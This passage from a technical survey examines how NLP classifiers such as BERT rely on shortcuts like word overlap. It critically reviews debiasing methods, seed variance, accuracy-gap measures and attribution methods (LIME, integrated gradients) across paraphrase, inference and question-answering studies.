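The published debiasing results don't clearly pass that test. ELECTRA-base is about the size of BERT-base, and its mean PAWS accuracy after six epochs was 62.3%. The best debiased BERT-base in the earlier table, trained with learned-mixin, had a mean PAWS accuracy of about 61% and lost more than four points on QQP. ELECTRA and BERT were pretrained differently, so this comparison can't separate the effect of longer training from that of a better starting point. A fair test would compare debiased and undebiased BERT after equal training, but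 Bandel and colleagues did not train BERT on QQP. Some debiasing methods also add training. For example, retraining on forgettable examples adds three epochs, which alone might explain part of its gain on PAWS.

Bandel and colleagues recommend large, fully trained models as baselines for this reason. They suggest that larger models learn more from rare training examples, such as QQP's few non-paraphrases with identical words. To support this, they compared pretrained models without fine-tuning on recent Wikipedia sentences the models had not seen. BERT-large had 4% lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) than BERT-base on the most probable sentences, but 15% lower on the least probable. This fits their explanation, though predicting an unusual sentence is different from learning an exception to a shortcut.

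Longer training does not always help. In question answering, Bandel and colleagues tested models on classifying whether a passage answers a question that shares most of its words. ELECTRA-large's HEUR score was 18.1 after one epoch and 18.8 after six.

For paraphrase, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, fine-tuned BERT-base on QQP 100 times for three epochs. Only the random seed varied, which set the starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training pairs. They then took pairs of models and moved in a straight line from one model's weights to the other's:

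θ(α) = α θ_A + (1 − α) θ_B, for α between 0 and 1

If the loss on QQP rises along the path between two models, a barrier separates them. Grouping the 100 models by these barriers produced two clusters. During training, some models near the edge of the smaller, lower-scoring cluster drifted towards the larger one, while models near the smaller cluster's center became more firmly settled there. More training of the same kind would probably not have moved those central models.

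Whether the clusters differ in their reliance on overlap is less clear. Their average F1 scores on PAWS-QQP were 43.6 and 42.4, both below the 44.0 that a program would score by always answering "paraphrase". Juneja and colleagues also found that QQP scores predicted the clusters better than PAWS scores did, and they concede that something other than overlap may distinguish the clusters.

### What else lowers the score

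A classifier that flips a coin gets half of the consistent pairs and half of the conflicting pairs right, so its HEUR score is 0. A perfect classifier also scores 0. On PAWS the reason is simple algebra. Accuracy on the conflicting pairs is the share of non-paraphrases that the classifier rejects, so one minus that accuracy is the share it wrongly accepts. With accuracies written as proportions,

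HEUR = a_consistent + (1 − a_conflicting) − 1 = 2q − 1

where q is how often the classifier answers "paraphrase", averaged over paraphrases and non-paraphrases with equal weight. If the shortcut predicts the same label for every test pair, the HEUR score only counts how often the classifier gives that label. It carries no information about whether the label goes to the right pairs. The mean accuracy does.

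Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of the paraphrases and 20% of the non-paraphrases, which gives it a HEUR score of 70. Randomly changing 40% of its "paraphrase" answers to "non-paraphrase" lowers its accuracy on paraphrases to 54% and raises its accuracy on non-paraphrases to 52%. The HEUR score drops to 2, which looks like near-complete debiasing, but mean accuracy falls from 55% to 53%.

Something similar happened in Bandel and colleagues' inference experiments on the overlap part of HANS. The HEUR score of BERT-mini, which has 11 million parameters, fell from 91.3 after one epoch to 28.4 after six, but its mean accuracy was 49.5% both times, no better than guessing. After six epochs, BERT-base and BERT-large had similar HEUR scores, 18.5 and 14.6, but their mean accuracies were 52.8% and 75.3%. BERT-large had learned to tell entailments from non-entailments, while BERT-base mostly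 just predicted "entailment" less often.

Among the debiasing results on PAWS, the clearest case comes from Utama and colleagues' experiment with a briefly trained bias-only model. Product of experts raised BERT-base's F1 for non-paraphrases from 17.6 to 69.4, while its F1 for paraphrases fell from 48.7 to 44.1. On QQP itself, the F1 for paraphrases fell from 87.9 to 77.4 and the F1 for non-paraphrases from 92.9 to 87.7. With the share of paraphrases in each set (31.3% for PAWS-QQP as a whole and about 37% for QQP), these scores can be converted into how often each model answers "paraphrase":

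| Pairs | BERT-base | With product of experts |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS paraphrases | *96%* | *50%* |
| PAWS non-paraphrases | *90%* | *35%* |
| QQP paraphrases | *88%* | *74%* |
| QQP non-paraphrases | *7%* | *10%* |

The HEUR score fell from about 86 to about −15, while mean accuracy on PAWS rose only from 53% to 58%. Most of the change therefore came from fewer "paraphrase" answers on PAWS.

The shift was not general, because the debiased model answers "paraphrase" slightly *more* often than before on QQP non-paraphrases, which overlap less. Among non-paraphrases, the gap between PAWS and QQP shrank from 83 points to 25. This is some evidence that reliance in the sense of R (the effect of changing overlap while the meaning relation stays the same) fell. The evidence is rough, because PAWS pairs differ from QQP pairs in more than overlap. Among true paraphrases the effect reversed, and the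 debiased model accepts fewer of the high-overlap pairs in PAWS than of the ordinary pairs in QQP. So the model depends less on overlap as a sign of paraphrase but has learned little about word order, which matches the prediction from the limiting case for product of experts in the previous section.

PAWS alone could not have supported that conclusion, because the HEUR score keeps overlap high and varies the meaning relation, which is the reverse of what R does. A low-overlap comparison is needed to distinguish a change in reliance from a general reluctance to answer "paraphrase".

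### Differences between training runs

Changing only the random seed can also change challenge-set scores a great deal. The best-known demonstration comes from natural language inference. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, varying only the seed. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development data. On HANS pairs with high overlap but no entailment, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66%.

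A researcher who trained one ordinary model and one debiased model could therefore see a gain of tens of points that came entirely from the seed. Some of the variation also comes from a distinct group of models. When Juneja and colleagues applied their weight-averaging test to these 100 models, 12 formed a separate cluster, which averaged 9.6% on the high-overlap non-entailments, compared with 30.1% for the rest.

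Standard paraphrase tests do not reveal this. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on QQP averaged 92.02% over five seeds, with a variance of 0.07 (a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point).

The size of the test set also matters. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset. The standard deviation of the test error rate across runs was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. The paper estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar pairs, it would be 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. Most of the variation between BERT-base runs therefore came from which pairs happened to be in the test set, while the BERT-large runs did differ in quality.

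PAWS-QQP's development set is small too, with 191 paraphrases and 486 non-paraphrases. RoBERTa-base's HEUR score after six epochs is 68.2, with a 95% margin of about plus or minus 5.6 points by the usual formula for sampling error. Two models tested on the same pairs share some of that error, so a comparison between them is more precise than this margin suggests. Even so, the 2.7-point differences between base and large models are too small to support a conclusion about the effect of model size.

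A larger challenge set would only partly solve the problem. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, explain why by splitting the variance of accuracy into two parts. Let C_i be 1 if a model labels example i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the number of examples. Across seeds,

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ_i Var(C_i) + (2/N²) Σ_{i<j} Cov(C_i, C_j)

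The variance term comes from examples whose answers change independently from one seed to the next, and it shrinks as the test set grows. Adding more examples of the same kind does not remove the covariance term, which comes from examples that models tend to get right or wrong together.

Over ten runs of BERT-base, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.24 points on MNLI's development set and 1.51 on HANS. If predictions on different examples had varied independently, the standard deviations would have been 0.18 on MNLI and 0.10 on HANS, so almost all the variation on HANS came from predictions changing together. HANS is built from templates, and when a model changes its answer to one sentence pair, it tends to do the same for others from the same template.

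Zhou and colleagues did not test PAWS. Its pairs should be more varied than HANS pairs because they come from real questions and people checked them, but the same word-swapping procedure produced them all. If a model becomes slightly less likely to label reordered questions as paraphrases, its predictions could change on many of these pairs at once.

Picking a better checkpoint does not remove the instability either. When Zhou and colleagues chose checkpoints using a held-out part of HANS, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation fell only from 1.57 to 1.51. They recommend running several seeds and reporting both parts of the variance.

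Debiasing can make results less stable. In the inference experiments in Utama and colleagues' *Mind the Trade-off*, BERT-base scored 61.1 ± 1.1 on HANS without debiasing, 69.2 ± 2.6 with product of experts, 64.9 ± 2.4 with learned-mixin, and 69.1 ± 1.2 with confidence regularization. The gain from product of experts is well outside this spread, but learned-mixin's gain of 3.8 points is much less certain, especially if it comes from only a few runs.

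### Prediction bias, a more cautious gap

Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, developed an accuracy gap that allows for sampling error and for the possibility that some examples are simply harder. They applied it to question answering on SQuAD, where a model has to find the answer to a question within a passage. They call the measure Prediction bias, and it works as follows:

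1. Choose a feature that a model might use as a shortcut, and compute it for every example. One of their seven features is word distance, the number of words between the answer and the nearest word from the question.
2. Split the examples into two groups at a threshold, such as a distance of seven words.
3. Draw 800 examples at random from each group, measure the model's accuracy on them, and repeat 100 times. This is called bootstrapping, and it shows how much the accuracy could vary with the choice of examples.
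4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results for each group. Subtract the top of the weaker group's range from the bottom of the stronger group's range. If the ranges overlap, the Prediction bias is 0.

For example, suppose a model answers 86% of the questions correctly in one group and 76% in the other. With samples of 800, the ranges are about 83.6–88.4% and 73.0–79.0%. The Prediction bias is the gap between these ranges, 83.6 − 79.0 = 4.6 points, while the raw gap is 10 points. The measure is meant as a lower bound, which is partly why its values look small next to HEUR scores.

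Mikula and colleagues also measure this gap for humans. SQuAD's validation questions have answers from three annotators, so they score the annotators against each other and take the smallest gap. A model's gap is evidence of a shortcut only where it exceeds the human gap. Among the features they tested, only answer length showed a considerable human gap, probably because it is harder to decide exactly where a long answer begins and ends. They also report accuracy on the weaker group, since a model can close the gap by getting worse on the stronger group.

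The choice of thresholds is less cautious. Each feature's threshold is the one that gives the largest gap for an undebiased BERT-base on the validation data, and the reported gap is measured on the same data. This probably inflates the gap for undebiased BERT-base somewhat, and so exaggerates the improvement from debiasing.

### Better scores on new data without less reliance

Mikula and colleagues used the measure to test the common assumption that if debiasing improves a model's results on other datasets, it must have reduced the model's reliance on shortcuts. They debiased BERT-base against six of the features, one at a time, using learned-mixin, confidence regularization and resampling, which repeats examples from the rarer group until both groups are equally common in training. They then tested each model on three question-answering datasets it had not trained on: NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA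 and AdversarialQA, whose question writers tried to fool a model. The scores are F1, which here measures how well the words of the predicted answer match those of the correct one.

| Method | Average change in F1 on the other datasets | Prediction bias for the targeted shortcut | Average rise in Prediction bias for other shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | −0.45 | fell in every case | 0.38 |
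| Learned-mixin | −5.31 | largest fall on average | 0.60 |
| Confidence regularization | +2.33 | fell in some cases, rose in others | 0.31 |

The method that reduced the targeted biases most did worst on new data. Only confidence regularization improved results on new data, and it did not reliably reduce the biases. When used against the word-distance shortcut, it raised F1 on the three datasets by an average of 2.8 points, but it also raised Prediction bias for word distance by 1.1 points. When used against the shortcut of words shared by the question and the passage, it raised F1 by 1.5 points and Prediction bias by 0.9.

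The last column of the table shows side effects. For each method, Mikula and colleagues took the cases where it most reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted, then measured reliance on the other shortcuts. On average, reliance on the other shortcuts increased.

They attribute the mismatch to biases that datasets share. If the answer tends to appear near words from the question in two datasets, a model that relies on this will do well on both. To test this, they trained RoBERTa-large on each of the other datasets and measured its Prediction bias on SQuAD. Every bias that a model learned from SQuAD also appeared in a model trained on at least one other dataset, and the TriviaQA model showed all of them more strongly. Only the AdversarialQA model showed less of every bias that exceeded the human level.

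The results on individual datasets fit this account. Averaged over the six shortcuts, confidence regularization raised scores by 5.9 points on NaturalQuestions and 1.3 on TriviaQA, but lowered them by 0.2 on AdversarialQA, where SQuAD's shortcuts are least likely to help.

Shared biases may not explain all of the gain, however. Utama and colleagues note that training on a teacher's predictions, as confidence regularization does, is known to improve performance by itself. Some of the gain could therefore be unrelated to shortcuts. Confidence regularization also needed about four times as many training steps as ordinary fine-tuning, and learned-mixin about 3.5 times as many, so here too a baseline trained for longer might show some of the same gain.

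The size of the changes is also uncertain. Mikula and colleagues trained each model once, and bootstrapping accounts for the choice of test examples but not for the random seed. A different seed might turn a rise of 1.1 points into a small fall. The broad pattern across the 18 combinations of method and shortcut is better supported than the result for any single combination.

Applying Prediction bias to paraphrase would take one change, which is to split pairs by whether they fit the overlap shortcut rather than by how much they overlap. In question answering, features such as word distance depend on where the correct answer is, so they already separate questions where the shortcut helps from questions where it misleads. Overlap does not depend on the label. High-overlap QQP pairs are mostly paraphrases and low-overlap pairs are mostly non-paraphrases, so a classifier that relied on overlap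 could do well on both groups and show no gap. The pairs that break the shortcut would have to include low-overlap paraphrases, which could come from the pairs that Nighojkar and Licato collected. A general shift towards "non-paraphrase" would then hurt on those paraphrases and help on high-overlap non-paraphrases, which removes the main weakness of the HEUR score on PAWS.

### When reliance moves to another shortcut

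In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues ask whether debiasing improves a model's understanding or just biases it in other directions. This is hard to answer with real datasets because nobody has a complete list of their shortcuts. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) therefore built six datasets with shortcuts they planted.

Three of the datasets use pairs of number sequences, and the model has to compare their first numbers, compare the sums of their first five numbers, or check whether either sum is divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three use pairs of English sentences and test synonyms and antonyms, logical "and" and "or", or the commonsense knowledge needed to work out what a pronoun refers to. The synonym task is the closest to paraphrase, with pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is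 the illness".

Each dataset has two planted shortcuts. The known shortcut is a single word or number that goes with one label. In the synonym task, replacing "hate" with "like" signals entailment and replacing it with "love" signals non-entailment. The hidden shortcut is a form of overlap. Both sentences begin with the same added phrase if the label is entailment, and with different phrases if it is not. Ravichander and colleagues debiased BERT against the known shortcut with reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization, without giving these methods any information about the hidden one.

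The study measured reliance as how often the model's prediction matched the label that a shortcut pointed to. The shortcuts are unrelated to the true label here, so 50% means no influence and 100% means the shortcut determines every prediction. When half the examples are consistent with the shortcut and half conflict with it, this figure equals (1 + HEUR)/2, with HEUR as a proportion. The figure is more informative here than on PAWS because each shortcut has one version for each label, so a general shift towards one label cancels out.

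Before debiasing, predictions matched the known shortcut 85% to 99% of the time. Reweighting and product of experts lowered this to between 47% and 50% on all six tasks, which counts as success by the usual standard. The table gives the results for the hidden shortcut, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | No debiasing | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
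| Compare first numbers | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| Compare sums | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
| Divisibility | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 82.5% |
| Logic | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% |
| Commonsense | 72.7% | 100% | 100% | 65.2% |

Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in every task. In the divisibility, synonym and commonsense tasks, the hidden shortcut determined almost every answer. Confidence regularization lowered reliance on the hidden shortcut in three of the six tasks, although Ravichander and colleagues describe the increase as consistent. It also reduced reliance on the known shortcut less than the other two methods did, and the known shortcut still matched 68% of predictions on the commonsense task.

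This result is unsurprising, because none of the three methods' losses favors the intended task over another easy cue. If the task is hard and another shortcut is available, learning that shortcut is the quickest way to lower the loss.

Accuracy on test examples without either shortcut fell in most of the 18 cases, and the largest gain was 2.5 points, for product of experts on the synonym task. Ravichander and colleagues also trained on versions of the data with the hidden shortcut removed. Accuracy on the task of comparing first numbers then rose from 86.7% to more than 95% with reweighting or product of experts. Accuracy stayed at 50% on divisibility and never rose above 53% on commonsense, so removing every planted shortcut did not make those tasks learnable for BERT.

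These datasets are artificial, with at most two planted shortcuts and correct labels throughout, so they show that reliance can shift but not how often it does in practice. DeBERTa-large, a larger and newer model, behaved similarly on the three English tasks. Ravichander and colleagues also added wrong labels to the synonym task's training data. The more they added, the more models trained with reweighting or product of experts relied on the hidden shortcut. This is a concern for QQP, whose labels are noisy.

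For a paraphrase classifier, the known shortcut is usually word overlap, and the hidden one could be a single word such as "not" or an unidentified feature. A classifier that switched from overlap to such a feature would have a lower HEUR score on PAWS, and its PAWS accuracy could also rise. Detecting the switch would require a separate test for each suspected feature, using pairs where that feature suggests the wrong label.

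## Attributing predictions to individual words

Measuring an accuracy gap can only test for reliance on a feature that someone has already identified. Attribution methods score how much each word in the input contributed to a single prediction, so a high score on an unexpected word could reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test for. Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from two of these methods: LIME, which deletes words and records how the output changes, and integrated gradients, which uses the network's derivatives.

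### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It needs only the classifier's outputs, and it explains one prediction at a time:

1. List the distinct words in the text. Each one is a feature that can be present (1) or absent (0).
2. Make many altered copies of the text, for example 5,000, by deleting random sets of words.
3. Run the classifier on each copy z and record its probability f(z) for the label.
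4. Weight each copy by its similarity to the original, π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the two texts and σ controls how fast the weight falls.
5. Select a small number of words and fit a linear model g to the classifier's outputs, minimizing Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))².

A word's coefficient in g is its attribution. It estimates how much the word's presence raises the probability, averaged over similar versions of the text.

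In one of the paper's examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class.

LIME is harder to apply to sentence pairs than to single sentences. If each distinct word is one feature, deleting "bad" removes it from both questions in the good-and-bad-person pair. The shortened questions still share all their words, so the overlap stays at 1 whichever words LIME deletes. A classifier that judged pairs by overlap alone would give every shortened copy of the pair the same probability, and LIME would give every word a score of zero.

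Treating each occurrence of a word as a separate feature only partly solves this. If "bad" is deleted only from the first question, its five remaining words all occur in the second, so the overlap is still 1. Deleting "bad" from one question and "good" from the other lowers the overlap to 0.8. This drop depends on the combination of deletions, which a linear model cannot represent.

### Integrated gradients

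A gradient measures how much the output would change if the input changed very slightly. It can miss an important feature if the output has already leveled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so x gets no credit.

Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real input x:

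IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

F is the classifier's output for the label. Each x_i is one number in a word's embedding, the vector that represents the word at the network's input. A common baseline sets every embedding to zero. In practice, a program computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line from the baseline to the input, averages them and multiplies the average by x_i − x′_i. A word's score is the sum of these results over all the numbers in its embedding.

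The scores have a property called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

If the classifier gives a pair a probability of 0.9 and the baseline 0.5, the scores add up to 0.4.

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the words. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients credits the whole change in output to x₁. Another method, which averages over every order in which the features could be added, credits half to each. They call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. The choice matters for paraphrase because a word match is also a joint feature, which exists only if the word is in both sentences.

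### Counting label cues among the top-ranked words

To turn attributions into a shortcut measure, one needs a list of words that predict a label in the training data. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, built theirs with local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ]

The logarithm is positive if label y is more common with word w than overall. The factor p(w, y), the frequency of the word and label together, gives more weight to common words. For example, if the two labels are equally common, a word that makes up 1% of the text and occurs with label y 60% of the time has an LMI of 0.0011, while a word that makes up 0.01% of the text and always occurs with y has an LMI of 0.00007.

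For each label, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues ranked all words by LMI and called the top 5% the head. This head consisted mostly of stop words, negations, punctuation and numbers. They then computed integrated gradients for the training examples of two tasks and counted how often BERT-base's highest-scoring words were in the head.

| Training data | Top word in the head | Either of the top two | Any of the top three |
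|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (natural language inference) | 25.3% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| FEVER (fact verification) | 10.8% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

The paper concludes that the models overuse these words. The counts are weak evidence for that, because stop words and punctuation make up a large part of any English text. A word picked at random from an MNLI pair would often be in the head too, and the paper doesn't report how often.

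Another count doesn't depend on a word list. In MNLI, the highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis for 75.8% of entailments, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral pairs, although the hypothesis is usually the shorter sentence. This suggests the model often classified pairs without properly comparing the two sentences.

The way they computed the scores limits both results. They applied integrated gradients only to the layers they had added on top of BERT, and these layers take BERT's output vectors as input. Each vector already contains information about the other words, so a high score for "not" may partly reflect those words. They also used the length of each word's vector of scores as its final score, which discards the sign and means the scores no longer satisfy completeness.

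Du, Manjunatha and colleagues then debiased the model with a variant of confidence regularization, which softened the training targets most for examples whose top two words included one from the head and whose attributions had changed little since the first epoch. BERT-base's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.2% to 58.0%. The paper shows a change in attributions for only one sentence pair, where the high scores were confined to the hypothesis before debiasing and covered both sentences afterwards. It does not repeat the count, and it notes that shortcut words still scored highly in some examples. A new count would not have been an independent test, because the attributions had helped to set the training targets.

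*The Reliability Paradox* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) applied the top-three count to five models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight tasks with a single text as input. The share of predictions with a top-three word in the head ranged from 51% for ALBERT on judging grammatical acceptability to 97% for BERT on classifying questions by type. However, the method counts both "awesome" and the exclamation mark in "This is awesome!" as shortcuts, so it measures the use of words that predict the label, whether or not they are good evidence for it.

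Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to separate shortcuts from words that are legitimate evidence for a label. They ranked words by attention weight, then kept those that were important in one dataset but not in another and that changed the model's accuracy when replaced by a synonym. In film reviews, shortcuts made up 2% of the top 50 words before this filtering and 32% after. So most of the words a sentiment classifier relies on are probably legitimate, and counting them all as shortcuts greatly overstates the problem.

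### Attributions during training

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, tracked attributions from one epoch to the next. To make them comparable, the method converts each word's attribution E_j into a share of the total:

share_j = |E_j| / Σ_k |E_k|

It then measures "explanation drift", which is 1 minus the rank correlation between a text's word shares in successive epochs. The drift is averaged over the same 500 validation examples each time. The Reasoning Stabilization Point is the earliest epoch at which the average drift over two consecutive epochs is no higher than the run's median drift.

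Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on a sentiment task and on QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. The stabilization point was epoch 3 in every run, which follows almost automatically from the definition. Five epochs give four drift values, for epochs 2 to 5. If drift falls every time, the median is the average of the values for epochs 3 and 4, so epoch 3 is the first to qualify.

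The paper's experiment with a planted shortcut is more useful. Dhayalkar put a token matching the label at the start of about 80% of the training examples and left the validation data clean. The planted token's share of the attribution peaked near epoch 3 in the run shown, while validation accuracy stayed fairly high. Accuracy still reflected the problem, since the best validation accuracy was 1.3 to 4.4 points lower than in training without the planted token.

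The experiment did not directly test reliance, for example by attaching the wrong token to test examples, and it did not include any debiased models. But researchers could compare a suspected word's attribution share before and after debiasing.

### Biased words in Chinese question matching

*Less Learn Shortcut* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2022) is the attribution study closest to English paraphrase classification. They fine-tuned BERT-base, RoBERTa-large and ERNIE, a Chinese language model, on LCQMC, a set of 238,766 pairs of Chinese questions labelled as matching or not matching. They tested the models on LCQMC's test set, the adversarial set DuQM, and OPPO, a set of questions from a dialogue app.

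The study calls a word biased if it occurs in at least three training pairs and at least 80% of those pairs have the same label. For example, the Chinese word for "handy" occurs in 35 pairs, 33 of which are labeled as matching. By this definition, 15,866 of the 58,230 words in the training data are biased, and 41.15% of the training pairs contain at least one of them. Biased words also occur in 26% of the pairs in the LCQMC test set, 32% in DuQM and 25% in OPPO.

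The threshold is loose for rare words. A word that occurs in exactly three pairs counts as biased if all three have the same label. Since 58% of LCQMC's training pairs match, this would happen by chance about 27% of the time (0.58³ + 0.42³). But chance does not fully explain the biased words, because it would tie more of them to "match" than to "no match", and the data contain more than twice as many tied to "no match".

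The models learned pairs with biased words more easily. Training loss fell faster than with a random order when Du, Yan and colleagues presented those pairs first in each epoch, and more slowly when they presented them last.

They then used LIME to rank the words in each test pair by their contribution to the prediction. Biased words ranked among the top four about 80% of the time on the LCQMC test set and DuQM, and 68% of the time on OPPO. Randomly chosen words, excluding stop words, did so significantly less often. These percentages are less striking because the questions are very short. A pair averages 11.1 words in the LCQMC test set and about 9.5 in the other two sets, so a word picked at random would be in the top four roughly 36% to 42% of the time. The chance is higher if LIME counts a word shared by both questions only once.

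A high rank does not show which way a word pushes the prediction. For that, Du, Yan and colleagues defined a tendency ratio for each label c:

T_c = (number of pairs the model labels c) / (number of pairs whose true label is c)

A value above 1 means the model gives the label too often. They computed T for all pairs that contain a word tied to label c, then for only those pairs in which such a word ranked first. If the words influence the model, the second figure should be higher. For "no match", it was an average of 7% higher on DuQM and also higher on the LCQMC test set. For "match", it was 26% higher on OPPO and 6% higher on DuQM, with almost no difference on the LCQMC test set.

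Selection probably inflates these differences. LIME ranks words by their contribution to the label the model predicted, so a word that pushes towards "no match" is more likely to rank first when the model predicts "no match".

OPPO was an exception for "no match", where the ratio was slightly lower when a biased word ranked first. Du, Yan and colleagues suspected that word overlap was interfering, since low overlap already pushes the model towards "no match". They therefore looked only at OPPO pairs with a small edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one question into the other.

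| Maximum edit distance | BERT's "no match" ratio, all pairs with a biased word | BERT's ratio, biased word ranked first | Average difference, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.833 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.821 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.847 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.866 | 0.909 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 0.910 | 0.933 | 0.022 |

Among nearly identical questions, the biased words had the expected effect. The column for all pairs also shows the effect of the overlap shortcut. On pairs at most one edit apart, BERT predicted "no match" only 74% as often as it was the true label, even though every pair contained a word tied to "no match". The two shortcuts can hide each other's effects, so testing one requires holding the other roughly constant.

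Their debiasing method, Less-Learn-Shortcut, reduces the weight of training pairs with biased words. Each biased word gets a score

b_w = max_c d_w^c + α f_w

where d_w^c is the share of the word's pairs that have label c, f_w is the number of pairs it occurs in, and α sets the importance of frequency. A pair's score b_e is normally the average over its biased words. If the words and the overlap point to different labels, the method uses only the lowest word score, so it reduces that pair's weight less. The weight of a pair in the loss is then

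weight = 1 − β (b_e − b_min) / (b_max − b_min)

where b_min and b_max are the lowest and highest scores of any pair with a biased word. With β = 0.5, for example, the weights range from 1 down to 0.5. Pairs without biased words keep a weight of 1.

| Model | Training | LCQMC test | DuQM | OPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | ordinary | 87.16 | 67.99 | 81.99 |
| BERT-base | Less-Learn-Shortcut | 87.86 | 69.20 | 81.84 |
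| ERNIE | ordinary | 87.63 | 70.08 | 82.56 |
| ERNIE | Less-Learn-Shortcut | 88.16 | 71.65 | 82.52 |
| RoBERTa-large | ordinary | 87.58 | 72.86 | 82.60 |
| RoBERTa-large | Less-Learn-Shortcut | 88.46 | 74.18 | 82.81 |

The paper's text reports improvements on all three test sets, but BERT and ERNIE lost a little accuracy on OPPO. All three models gained 1.2 to 1.6 points on DuQM. Reweighting with a bias-only model did about as well on DuQM for ERNIE (71.68%) and RoBERTa (73.91%), but not for BERT (67.79%).

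DuQM has the same weakness as PAWS-QQP. Since 7,318 of its 10,121 pairs do not match, a program that always answered "no match" would score 72.3%, more than BERT or ERNIE scores with either kind of training. BERT could have risen from 67.99% to 69.20% by answering "no match" slightly more often.

Du, Yan and colleagues could have repeated two measurements on the debiased models, using LIME to see how often biased words still ranked in the top four and checking whether the tendency ratios had changed. The paper reports only the debiased models' accuracy. It therefore shows that biased words contribute heavily to the predictions of ordinary models, but not that Less-Learn-Shortcut reduces that contribution.

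### Comparing attributions before and after debiasing

Attributions measured before and after debiasing may differ in scale, because debiasing often makes a classifier less confident. Suppose the original classifier gives a pair log-odds of 3.0 for "paraphrase", a probability of 0.95. (Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "paraphrase" to the probability of "non-paraphrase".) Suppose also that the baseline's log-odds are 0, and that integrated gradients assigns 1.2 to a suspected shortcut word and 1.8 to all the other words together.

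Now suppose that debiasing only divides the classifier's log-odds by three for every input. The pair's log-odds drop to 1.0, a probability of 0.73. Because integrated gradients satisfies what Sundararajan and colleagues call linearity, the attributions shrink in proportion to the output, to 0.4 and 0.6. The suspected word's raw attribution has fallen by two-thirds, but its share is still 40%, and the debiased classifier gives every pair the same label as the original did.

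With two labels, confidence regularization's softening formula multiplies the teacher's log-odds by 1 − p_b. The bias-only model's p_b is high on most QQP pairs, so a model trained on the softened targets will have small attributions for almost every word.

The drop in raw attribution is real in one sense, because R, the measure of reliance defined earlier, is a difference in probabilities and would shrink too. But the classifier's response to the meaning of the sentences would also shrink, and debiasing is not meant to reduce that.

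Shares correct for scale, but they can mislead because a word's share can fall while its attribution stays the same. Suppose the suspected word keeps its attribution of 1.2 after debiasing, while the other words now contribute +3.0 and −1.2. The log-odds are still 3.0 and the word's effect has not changed, but its share has dropped from 40% to 22% (1.2 out of 5.4), only because the other words' contributions now have opposite signs. Ranks, as in the top-four count, are also unaffected by scale, but they ignore how large the scores are.

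A sound comparison would therefore report raw attributions in log-odds, attribution shares, and each classifier's confidence, all on the same pairs. It would also report each classifier's output on the baseline input, because retraining can change that output and, by completeness, the attributions explain only the difference from it.

### Overlap needs scores for pairs of words

No normalization solves the other problem, which is that overlap is a relation between words. Let x₁ be 1 if "bad" occurs in the first sentence and x₂ be 1 if it occurs in the second. Compare two toy classifiers:

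- F = x₁x₂, which responds only if the word is in both sentences.
- F = (x₁ + x₂)/2, which adds half a point for each occurrence, with or without a match.

When "bad" appears in both sentences of a pair, both classifiers output 1, and integrated gradients gives each occurrence a score of 0.5 for either classifier. Yet only the classifier that computes the product x₁x₂ depends on the word matching across the two sentences.

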